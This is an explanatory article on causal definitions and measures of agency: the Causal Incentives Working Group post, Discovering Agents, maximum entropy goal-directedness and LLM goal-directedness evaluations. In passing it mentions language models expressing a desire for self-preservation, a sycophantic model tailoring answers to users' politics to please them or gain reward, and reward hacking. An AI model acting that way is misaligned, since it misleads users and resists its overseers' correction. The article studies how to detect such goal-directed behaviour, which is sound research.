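# "Agency from a Causal Perspective": causal models of agents and their goals

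## What the post claims, and the causal models it uses

"Agency from a Causal Perspective" is an essay about what it means for a system to have goals. Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Rhys Ward, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published it in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI systems do what people want. They wrote on behalf of the Causal Incentives Working Group, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities who use causal models to study agents and their incentives.

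The central claim of "Agency from a Causal Perspective" is that a system has goals to the extent that its behaviour would change if its actions had different consequences. For example, a man who waters his lawn to keep it green would stop if water no longer had any effect on grass. The post represents this dependence with a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that setting A can directly change B.

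The essay is the third of five posts in the Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks). The first post introduces the project and the second teaches causal models. The last two deal with incentives and with reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend. The third post lays a foundation for the posts that follow and sketches a research programme, so it contains both definitions and pointers to work that nobody had yet done.

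### Agency as goal-directedness

"Agency" has many meanings across philosophy, social science and AI research. MacDermott and colleagues use it to mean goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in some direction. They judge this by behaviour, so a system can qualify without consciousness or any internal representation of a goal. Bacteria, football teams, governments and the characters that a language model plays all qualify. Because the definition covers only systems that act, it excludes a completely paralysed person, whom other definitions of agency would include.

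In the sequence's opening post, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues explain why agency matters to alignment research by comparing a misaligned agent with an asteroid. An asteroid on course for Earth doesn't intend harm and won't resist being deflected, whereas an agent might resist, because many goals are easier to reach with more influence over the world. Developers nevertheless have strong reasons to build agents, which could carry out research independently or even run companies. MacDermott and colleagues therefore want a way to tell whether a model is dangerously agentic, and a way to design systems that either lack agency (such as an "oracle" that only answers questions) or have it in a safe form. They also expect the concept of agency to help with interpretability and the study of how systems generalise.

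The post's other motivation is human agency. Everitt and colleagues mention the concern that content recommenders undermine users' ability to pursue long-term goals, and a theory of agency should be able to describe that loss. They add that artificial agents might one day deserve moral consideration.

### Mr Jones and his sprinkler

In the post's running example, Mr Jones can turn on his garden sprinkler or leave it off. The authors model his decision as a random variable with two outcomes, watering and not watering. This doesn't commit them to any view of free will. The choice may have causes, and an observer may be able to predict it, as long as it could in some sense go either way. A second variable represents how green the grass becomes, and an arrow runs from the sprinkler to it.

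Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023) assign probabilities to this small graph in *Causality*, the second post of the sequence. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance if it is off, so it turns green with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Somebody who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59% (0.30 divided by 0.51), but somebody who paints the grass green should leave it at 30%, because painting the grass reveals nothing about the sprinkler.

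Painting the grass is an intervention, which means setting a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside and observing what changes. Turning on the sprinkler by hand is also an intervention. It replaces the 30% rule with "always on", so the grass is certain to be green. The arrow points from sprinkler to grass because intervening on the sprinkler changes the grass, but not the other way around. A record of how often the sprinkler is on and the grass is green together could not establish the arrow's direction, since the same frequencies fit either one.

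Nothing in the graph so far makes Mr Jones an agent, since a faulty valve that opened at random on 30% of days would produce the same graph. An influence diagram labels each variable as a decision, which an agent chooses, a utility, which the agent is trying to make high, or a chance variable, which covers everything else. If the model includes rain, then rain is a chance variable, the sprinkler is a decision and greenness is a utility. An arrow from rain to sprinkler means that Mr Jones sees the weather before he chooses. His policy is the rule that maps what he observes to what he does. An optimal policy turns the sprinkler on when it is not raining (what he does in the rain makes no difference). But the modeller has simply declared that Mr Jones wants green grass, and nothing in the diagram could prove that label wrong.

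The post adds a second layer of variables to the causal graph. Each ordinary, or object-level, variable is paired with a mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism variable is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's is the way grass responds to different amounts of water. A graph with both layers, and with the arrows between the mechanisms, is called a mechanised causal graph. It makes a new sort of experiment possible, in which we change how the grass responds to water, for example by laying turf that needs less of it. If Mr Jones then waters less, the graph should have an arrow from the grass mechanism to the sprinkler policy.

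That arrow is the formal counterpart of "he waters because it makes the grass green". The "because" implies that he would not water the grass if doing so had no such effect, and the experiment tests this by removing the effect and checking whether he still waters. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which supplies the post's formal method, gives the contrasting case of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same if the pipe were wider, so there is no arrow from the pipe's mechanism to anything about the rock, and therefore the rock has no goal, however well it fits.

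Water acts on grass, but this arrow runs from the grass to the watering, and MacDermott and colleagues speak of "backwards causality". The arrow begins at a standing fact about how the grass responds to water, which Mr Jones can learn before he decides anything, so nothing travels back in time. Kenton and colleagues make the idea concrete with repeated episodes. A change to a mechanism holds in every episode, so the agent has a chance to learn of it. In the garden, the new turf stays down all summer, Mr Jones notices that it thrives on little water, and he settles into a different routine, which is his policy. Drawing such arrows breaks with a common assumption in causal modelling, that a system's mechanisms are independent of one another, because the assumption fails for agents.

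Suppose instead that a neighbour secretly sprays the lawn green one night. This changes the object-level variable once, after Mr Jones has settled on his policy, so he cannot adapt the policy to it. The sequence calls this a post-policy intervention. Laying the new turf with his knowledge is a pre-policy intervention, which changes a mechanism and allows him to adapt. The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) apply the distinction to a pair of AI systems, one of which gives feedback on the other. If someone alters the feedback system so that it always approves, the learning system may change its policy, but only if it has information about the alteration. An evaluator who tested only the case where it lacks that information would find no adaptation, and could wrongly conclude that the learning system was not seeking approval.

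All of this depends on the frame, the choice of variables and boundaries used to judge whether a system is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues note in a footnote that if the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency in the sprinkler graph, although he can still walk round his garden and a graph with a variable for his walks would show it. *Discovering Agents* similarly admits that in some cases two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers about whether an agent is present, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) builds a larger argument on this. A reader raised a related worry in the comments under *Causality*, and the reply from the authors' side was that once everyone agrees how to measure and set each variable, the result of an experiment does not depend on who runs it. That seems right, but whoever draws the graph still has to choose the variables. A developer and an auditor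 who chose different ones could disagree about the same model even if neither made a mistake in the experiments.

### The dimensions of agency

MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They list eight dimensions along which it can vary, and tie these to the strength or quality of different causal relationships.

Degrees of freedom, a phrase the authors take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, are the range of outcomes the decision variable can take. A thermostat can choose only the heater's output, while most people have a wide repertoire of movements and words. The post offers no measure of degrees of freedom beyond this set of outcomes. Influence is the strength of the arrow from the decision to its consequences. A language model has little influence while only its developers talk to it, and far more once millions of people can reach it. The authors point to three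 existing measures of influence. Causal channel capacity is roughly the amount of information an actor can send into an outcome through its choice of action. Performative power is the extent to which the operator of an algorithm can change the behaviour of the people subject to it. Power in Markov decision processes (models of step-by-step choice) is how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of possible goals.

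Adaptation means changing policy in response to a change in the mechanisms of the environment or the goal. The arrow into Mr Jones's policy represents it. The authors regard adaptation as the most important ingredient, and it accounts for four of the eight dimensions.

Speed is how quickly the policy changes. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. The authors suggest measuring speed with mechanism interventions at different timescales. They also use Dennett's ranking of creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models in the highest category because a model learns from human writing in training and can learn more from a prompt.

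Effectiveness is how well the agent does after the change, and the post suggests comparing its performance with and without the intervention. A raw comparison can mislead because the intervention may also change the best achievable performance. Suppose a drought arrives, and Mr Jones's lawn goes from 95 green days in a hundred to 70, while the best possible policy would have managed 100 before the drought and only 80 after it. Most of his loss is then due to the drought, and his regret, the gap between the best achievable performance and his own, has risen from 5 days to 10. The performance measure the post mentions is regret, in particular worst-case regret, the largest such gap across a set of situations.

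The other two aspects concern the changes an agent can cope with. Robustness is the range of changes to the environment to which the agent adapts appropriately, such as new turf, a drought or a leaking hose. Retargetability, or task generality, is the range of changes to the goal that it can adapt to. If Mr Jones wanted a dry lawn for a party, he would leave the sprinkler off, whereas a device built only to keep soil wet would carry on watering. The post measures each aspect by the set of interventions the agent handles. The authors say a later post will present a theorem that adaptation requires a causal model.

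The post defines coherence as the similarity of the goals behind different decisions. It identifies the goal behind a decision by the mechanism interventions to which the agent adapts. For example, Mr Jones changes his watering when his lawn's need for water changes but ignores changes to the lawn next door, so his goal concerns his own grass.

The post's example of inferring a goal is a sycophantic language model, which fits its answers to the user's political leanings. The post says the model might have the goal of pleasing the user or of getting more reward. As long as pleased users give high rewards, both goals predict the same answers, and only an intervention that separates them, such as rewarding answers that users dislike, could decide between them. The post does not discuss the possibility that a model had merely memorised "conservative user, conservative answer", which would produce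 the same pattern with one fixed policy. The behaviour counts as adaptation only if the policy itself changes when the modeller changes what pleases people. Kenton and colleagues turn comparisons of this sort into algorithms.

The authors illustrate coherence by asking why governments can pursue large infrastructure projects over decades while language agents such as AutoGPT, an early program that had a language model set and carry out its own subtasks, "veer off course quickly". That was a fair description of language agents in 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An agent that lost its goal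 after a few steps could hardly finish such tasks, although task length is not the same as coherence in the post's sense.

The last of the eight is self-preservation, included because an agent that does not persist cannot coherently pursue anything. In causal terms, it is an agent's preference about its own policy and goals. The post suggests that a further layer of the model could represent this preference, with mechanism variables for the mechanism variables. It proposes no way to measure self-preservation, but notes that the language models of the time expressed a desire for it, while satellite navigation systems and content recommenders show no such drive. By the post's own standard, an expressed desire is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a model that behaved differently when its actions had different consequences for its survival.

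The post adds two supplements to these, separation from the environment and perception. A cell wall, skin or the encryption of a company's internal emails separates an agent from its environment. The post proposes capturing this boundary with d-separation, a test on the graph for whether the variables on one side still carry information about those on the other once the boundary variables are known. Perception is the amount of information the agent has about its environment, which an influence diagram represents with arrows into the decision, like the one from rain to sprinkler. The post gives no measure of perception.

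### A profile without a total

The post gives no formula for combining the dimensions into one quantity. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but this doesn't settle where AlphaGo belongs. DeepMind's Go-playing program is more coherent than a human but has far fewer degrees of freedom, so deciding which is more of an agent requires weighing coherence against degrees of freedom. They list this among their open questions, asking whether a small set of mutually independent dimensions underlies the rest, and guess that influence, adaptation, coherence and similar dimensions might set an upper limit on overall goal-directedness.

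Later papers still list different properties of agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a causal definition from Kenton and colleagues and grades systems on how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, and offers them only as a starting point. Goal persistence is close to coherence, but a system whose goal is easy to change scores high on retargetability and low on preference rigidity.

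The lack of a total measure of agency matters less because the research programme's most practical proposal depends on keeping the dimensions separate. Evolution has probably selected for all of them together in living things, but engineers don't have to combine them. A navigation system, for example, already steers towards a goal without any drive to protect itself. The authors think that if developers can avoid building coherent, self-preserving agents, either deliberately or accidentally, people might get most of the benefits of AI with a fraction of the danger. They also ask how agency emerges from parts that have less of it, and when a digital assistant increases or reduces its user's agency. They raise, but leave open, the question of whether anyone can measure goal-directedness in language models and in people.

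## How experiments can reveal an agent and its goal

The modeller who drew the sprinkler graph chose to label green grass as Mr Jones's goal. *Discovering Agents* (2022, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023) describes experiments that could show whether such a label is correct. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. From this definition they derive a procedure that takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on them, and returns a game graph with every decision and utility labelled.

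### A rival definition

An earlier definition, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), needs no experiments. It compares two ways of predicting what a system does. One describes the system as a device, a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. The other describes it as an agent that pursues a particular goal with occasional mistakes. The method gives the two descriptions equal odds at the start, then uses Bayes' rule to update them on the system's behaviour. In a small grid world with four coloured balloons, it classified a triangle as a device when the triangle ran in circles, and as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1, when the triangle headed straight for the magenta balloon.

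On this view, a system is an agent if a goal compresses its behaviour, meaning that naming the goal takes less space than listing everything the system does. Kenton and colleagues see two problems. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress. Second, compression depends only on what the system actually does, so a result that came about by luck can look intended. For example, the exact size of the rock in the pipe might take many digits to write down, while "whatever size stops the water" is brief and gives the same answer, so the rock could count as an agent. Widening the pipe would reveal the mistake. The drawback of the causal definition is that applying it requires widening the pipe, or at least knowing what would happen if it were widened, whereas Orseau and colleagues need only a record of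 behaviour.

### The mouse on the ice

The main worked example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The graph has three object-level variables in a chain: the mouse's decision, its new position, and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the iciness p, and the cheese's placement q.

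A mouse that sets off to the right finds the cheese if it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is therefore pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, against 0.30 for setting off to the left. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will set off to the left. Because its policy responds to q, the graph gets an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side also reverses the best choice, so the graph gets an arrow from the position mechanism to the policy.

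| p (moves as intended) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

The last row shows why the size of the change matters. Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 at the start. Lowering q to 0.6 cuts this difference to 0.1, but going right is still better, so the policy stays the same. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the cheese made no difference to the mouse. The full procedure avoids this mistake by trying every setting.

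So far the two arrows look alike, although the mouse presumably cares about cheese and not about squares. The experimenter can tell the goal from the means by cutting links in the graph. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese on the toss of a coin, wherever it stands, and has learned this. Its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. Getting the cheese is the last variable in the graph, so it has no outgoing link to cut, and the mouse's response to q doesn't depend on any later variable. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy is therefore a terminal edge, an arrow between mechanisms which shows that an agent cares about a variable for its own sake.

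A terminal edge must also pass a test of whether the mouse responds because of what its movement achieves. The experimenter could carry the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. If the mouse was moving to get cheese, it now has no reason to care where the cheese is, so its response to q should disappear. If the response persisted, something other than the consequences of moving would have to explain it.

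### The procedure and its guarantee

Kenton and colleagues generalise these steps to any list of variables. To test whether A directly affects B, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, so that A cannot affect B through a third variable, then varies A and checks whether B changes. Repeating this for every pair of variables, including mechanism variables, produces the mechanised causal graph. The cutting tests then identify its terminal edges.

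A variable is labelled a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the cheese mechanism to the policy, so movement is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility and position is a chance variable. In a plain chain of three causes, where no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agent.

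The running time rises quickly with the number of variables, because ruling out an arrow between two of them may require trying every combination of settings for the rest. With twenty two-valued variables, that means up to 262,144 combinations of the other eighteen for each pair. In a comment on the forum post announcing the paper, Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which accounts for the number of pairs but not for the combinations tried for each pair. Faster methods exist for systems that meet extra conditions. Kenton also suggested merging variables into coarser ones, which he expected would still show whether any agent is present, but not how many there are.

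The paper's first theorem guarantees a correct result under five assumptions:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Paths from its decisions to its utilities join them all into a single cluster, which is separate from every other agent's.
2. Agents choose the best policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms. Where there are several agents, each responds optimally to the others.
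3. Agents break ties in a fixed way, so none of them switches policy for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges pointing into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents can learn of the change.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that the procedure recovers the true game graph exactly, including its arrows, labels and division into agents. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure will still find a decision if the graph includes the agent's goal or a step towards it, the goal matters enough to shape behaviour, and the experimenter can make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But it may also label things as decisions that are not.

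The theorem is less help in judging the definition itself, because its fourth assumption simply stipulates that nothing other than a decision responds to consequences as a decision does. The theorem shows that the procedure finds agents if only agents adapt in this way, but a sceptic would question whether only agents do. The second assumption is also hard to meet in practice, since a mouse that never learned the cheese's new position would look no different from a rock.

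Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, and give two examples in which breaking it leads to a wrong graph. One is an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching the human. The human and robot have the same utility, so terminal edges connect all their decisions to one variable, and the procedure merges the two into a single agent. The mechanised graph is still correct, but the procedure makes an error when it sorts decisions into agents. A condition on what each agent remembers might separate the two, but Kenton and colleagues leave this to future work.

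The other example is an agent whose policy affects its payoff, though no single decision does. Kenton and colleagues present it abstractly, but a café can illustrate it. The owner decides each morning how good the coffee will be, and a customer decides whether to come in before tasting it. Today's coffee can't attract today's customer, so no path leads from the owner's decision to the day's takings. A policy of good coffee does raise the takings, because the customer learns of it and comes more often. The procedure misses this motive because it fixes the customer's policy while testing the owner's, and an owner whose customers will never change their habits gains nothing from good coffee. It therefore labels both the coffee and the takings as chance variables.

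### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The old thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by the causal definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to most products of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The policy is frozen after training and doesn't adapt when its actions begin to have different effects, so on its own it is generally not an agent. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in the altered environment.

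Orseau and colleagues judge these cases differently. They see the thermostat as borderline, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. But they see a strong case for explaining AlphaGo's policy network (the part that proposes moves) by goals, even when it plays without searching ahead, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Under the causal definition, that network is not an agent once training ends.

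Roman Leventov, commenting on the announcement by Kenton and colleagues, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find "a system with its creation process" a strange object. The paper concedes that the idea may seem inconvenient, but presents it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. When another commenter, Ryan Carey, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Everitt answered similarly that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it gets its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He suggested the name "proper agents" for systems such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

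Finding that a frozen policy is not an agent therefore provides little reassurance. A policy that competently steered towards a harmful outcome would be just as dangerous if only its training process qualified as an agent. Kenton and colleagues hold that the analysis should often include the creation process when the purpose is to detect goal-directed behaviour.

Language models are harder to classify, and the paper doesn't discuss them, so what follows is an inference from the definition. A model's weights are usually frozen while people use it, but it can learn from its prompt. For example, a model playing a text game in which someone has swapped the commands "north" and "south" might work this out after a few wrong turns and reverse its commands. Whether this model is an agent by itself depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the entire rule that maps any possible text to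 a response, then training fixed that rule, and the model is not an agent without its training. If the policy is the rule by which the model picks moves at a given stage of the game, then the earlier turns have changed that rule in response to a change in what its actions do, and the model is an agent by itself. The narrower reading seems better, because on the broader one, a person who learns could also be described as following a single fixed rule from a lifetime of observations to actions, and so would not count as adapting.

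Swapping the controls shows whether the model's rule itself can change. Just moving a target that the model can see would be a poor test because, as with the sycophantic model, one fixed rule ("go to the target") could produce the new behaviour.

### Which variables are mechanisms?

The procedure can give two answers for the text game because someone must first sort the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, made this his main objection in the comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues. He argued that, for a physical system, one must first know what counts as a policy and which influences on it count as representing the effects of the agent's actions. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition brings some conceptual clarity, but that it shows how hard it is to identify agents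 more than how to identify them.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make the same objection with the example of a mouse that knows where the cheese is before moving. If the modeller treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable, the arrow from it to the mouse's movement represents perception, and the procedure finds no agent. If the modeller declares the same variable to be a mechanism, the arrow represents adaptation and the procedure finds an agent, even though the two graphs describe essentially the same system. MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both papers, so this criticism comes from inside the project. The 2024 paper's alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works on ordinary causal graphs and measures how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes or no.

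Everitt agreed with Carey that the formalism relies on the division, and pointed to an appendix of *Discovering Agents* that derives the division for repeated games. The appendix considers a program that repeatedly picks one of several options, as a gambler picks slot machines, and receives a payout. Choices and payouts happen afresh in each round, so they are object-level variables. The payout odds and the choice rule are mechanisms. The odds influence the first payout, which influences the rule the program uses in the second round. If the modeller leaves the first round out of the graph, this chain becomes a direct arrow from the payout odds to the choice rule, which is what the procedure looks for.

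That answer works well when a situation repeats and the agent learns between rounds. It helps less with a model that works out the swapped commands within a single game. Leventov similarly argued that people and other agents capable of reflection can change their policy after one event, and that those who deal with them can take this into account. A graph in which policies are constant within each round leaves out such changes.

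Everitt also replied that the work's main value is conceptual clarification. He first called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant", but said he had put it slightly too strongly after a commenter pointed out how often the paper mentions experiments, empirical data and real systems. He maintained that the experiment only needs to be possible in principle, because that gives the concept of an agent a definite meaning even if nobody runs it. On that view, the objection only slightly weakens the definition as a way to make arguments about agents precise. But it is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes to use the procedure to determine whether an unfamiliar AI system contains an agent.

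### Agency relative to a frame

Even when everyone agrees which variables are mechanisms, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. If the graph contains the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and correctness as a utility. If the modeller omits only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller omits only correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility, as though the designer wanted that kind of thermometer for its own sake. All three descriptions are reasonable, and Kenton and colleagues accept that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to the choice of variables. They advise choosing variables that cover what the modeller cares about and that somebody can measure and set, with no value of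 one variable logically excluding a value of another.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the point to four properties of an agent: having a boundary, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting. A programmer could draw a learning program's boundary to include or exclude its random number generator. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, an argument the paper adapts from Kenton and colleagues. Without a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having 20 degrees as its goal. A fixed rule adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change. The language model in the text game is ambiguous in the same way.

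Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of the system. They propose examining how a system processes information, and argue that genuine agency requires the rules of processing to change with the system's past activity. They present this condition, which a thermostat fails, as necessary but not sufficient.

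Agency can depend on a frame without being subjective, just as a car's speed does. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the experiments determine whether there is an agent. The objection is stronger against *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, which describes the choice of frame as arbitrary, than against Kenton and colleagues, who give reasons for preferring some frames to others. Kagan and colleagues face the same problem. They list on/off thermostats among systems without memory, but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, among systems with internal states. The difference seems to be whether the description includes the device's current state, which someone has to decide before applying their test.

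## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In their 2023 post, MacDermott and colleagues left open whether anyone could measure goal-directedness. Researchers have since proposed two main kinds of measure, which can disagree about the same system. One scores how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. The other scores how much of its ability a system uses on a goal that someone gives it.

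### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues defined the first measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It rests on Dennett's view that people are right to credit a system with a goal when this helps them predict its behaviour. A goal alone predicts little, because a system might pursue it well or badly. MEG therefore allows for every level of competence:

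1. Suppose a goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a number.
2. For each average utility that some policy could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour. A policy's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actions the system took, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and worse ones score below 0.
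4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which gives every action the same probability.

Entropy measures randomness. The prediction uses the most random policy at each level of success to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The supposed goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single choice, the most random policy at a given level of success picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. The policy goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2 (using natural logarithms). With this β, the policy best predicts the mouse and scores 0.8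 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If it goes to the cheese 95% of the time, its MEG is only 0.49, so even occasional mistakes lower the score considerably.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. First, rescaling the utilities does not change MEG. If the cheese is worth twice as much, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. Second, MEG is zero for a policy that acts uniformly at random, and it can never exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. Ten two-way choices can therefore give a MEG of at most 6.9. Because MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal, and longer tasks provide more evidence, raw scores from tasks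 of different lengths are not comparable. Third, MEG is zero for any goal that the system cannot influence. Every policy then does equally well, so the most random one is the uniform policy, and assuming that the system has the goal does not improve predictions of its behaviour.

Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to tell the two apart.

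Evaluators often don't know which goal to test for. An auditor might suspect that a content recommender is steering its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. The auditor can then search a class of utility functions for the highest MEG score. But a high score may not identify the system's ultimate goal. Suppose that, once tomorrow's situation is known, today's decision gives no further information about next week's. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system must then appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's situation as towards next week's. This means that evaluators don't need to look far ahead, but also that MEG can't distinguish means from ends, which the link-cutting experiments in *Discovering Agents* can do.

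### The windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while a wind blows it one square upwards 30% of the time. It gets +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of the best possible policy for each width. They calculated MEG for the actual reward, then used a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy.

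| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The middle column broadly fits this, apart from the small rise at four squares. The right-hand column stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better than the real one does. In the first row, the search should have found a utility function at least as good as the actual reward, but it can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

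In the other experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time. With 10% random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward, while the searched figure was 26.1. At 50%, they were 0.20 and 2.9. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep for so little noise. This is probably because the predicting policies make serious mistakes rarely and minor ones often, whereas an agent acting at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. If so, MEG depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their number.

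The choice of variables also affects the score. Any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that computing a language model's MEG towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. The score may also be misleadingly low if the modeller omits the variable a system cares about. MacDermott and colleagues advise treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score does not rule out a goal.

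The score also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the grid. A false goal may also predict behaviour well if it coincides with the real one in the situations observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could expose such goals, but leave this to future work. They also warn that computing MEG, which requires running other policies in the same environment, may be intractable for large systems.

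### The share of its ability that a model uses

A mouse might miss the cheese because it doesn't much want it or because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, don't separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

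(actual performance − random performance) / (best possible performance given its capabilities − random performance)

Suppose the mouse's nose points to the correct side 80% of the time and the mouse always follows it. Its average utility is 0.6, the best it could do with that nose. Random movement would average 0, so this formula gives a goal-directedness of 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. Its MEG is still 0.19 if the graph shows it responding to the cheese's actual position. Adding a variable for what the mouse smells raises MEG to the full 0.69, but the modeller has to know about the nose to do this.

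Everitt and colleagues had language models build towers from three, four or five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10%. The models knew that they could measure repeatedly to get a better estimate. There were four tasks:

- build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height;
- given the heights, name the split of the blocks into two towers that makes them as equal as possible;
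- build those towers as well, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia;
- do all this without being told the heights.

To estimate each model's capabilities, the researchers tested the component skills separately, such as measuring one block or building a specified tower. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests. For example, a tower of two randomly picked blocks averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but builds towers of 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over the random average when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

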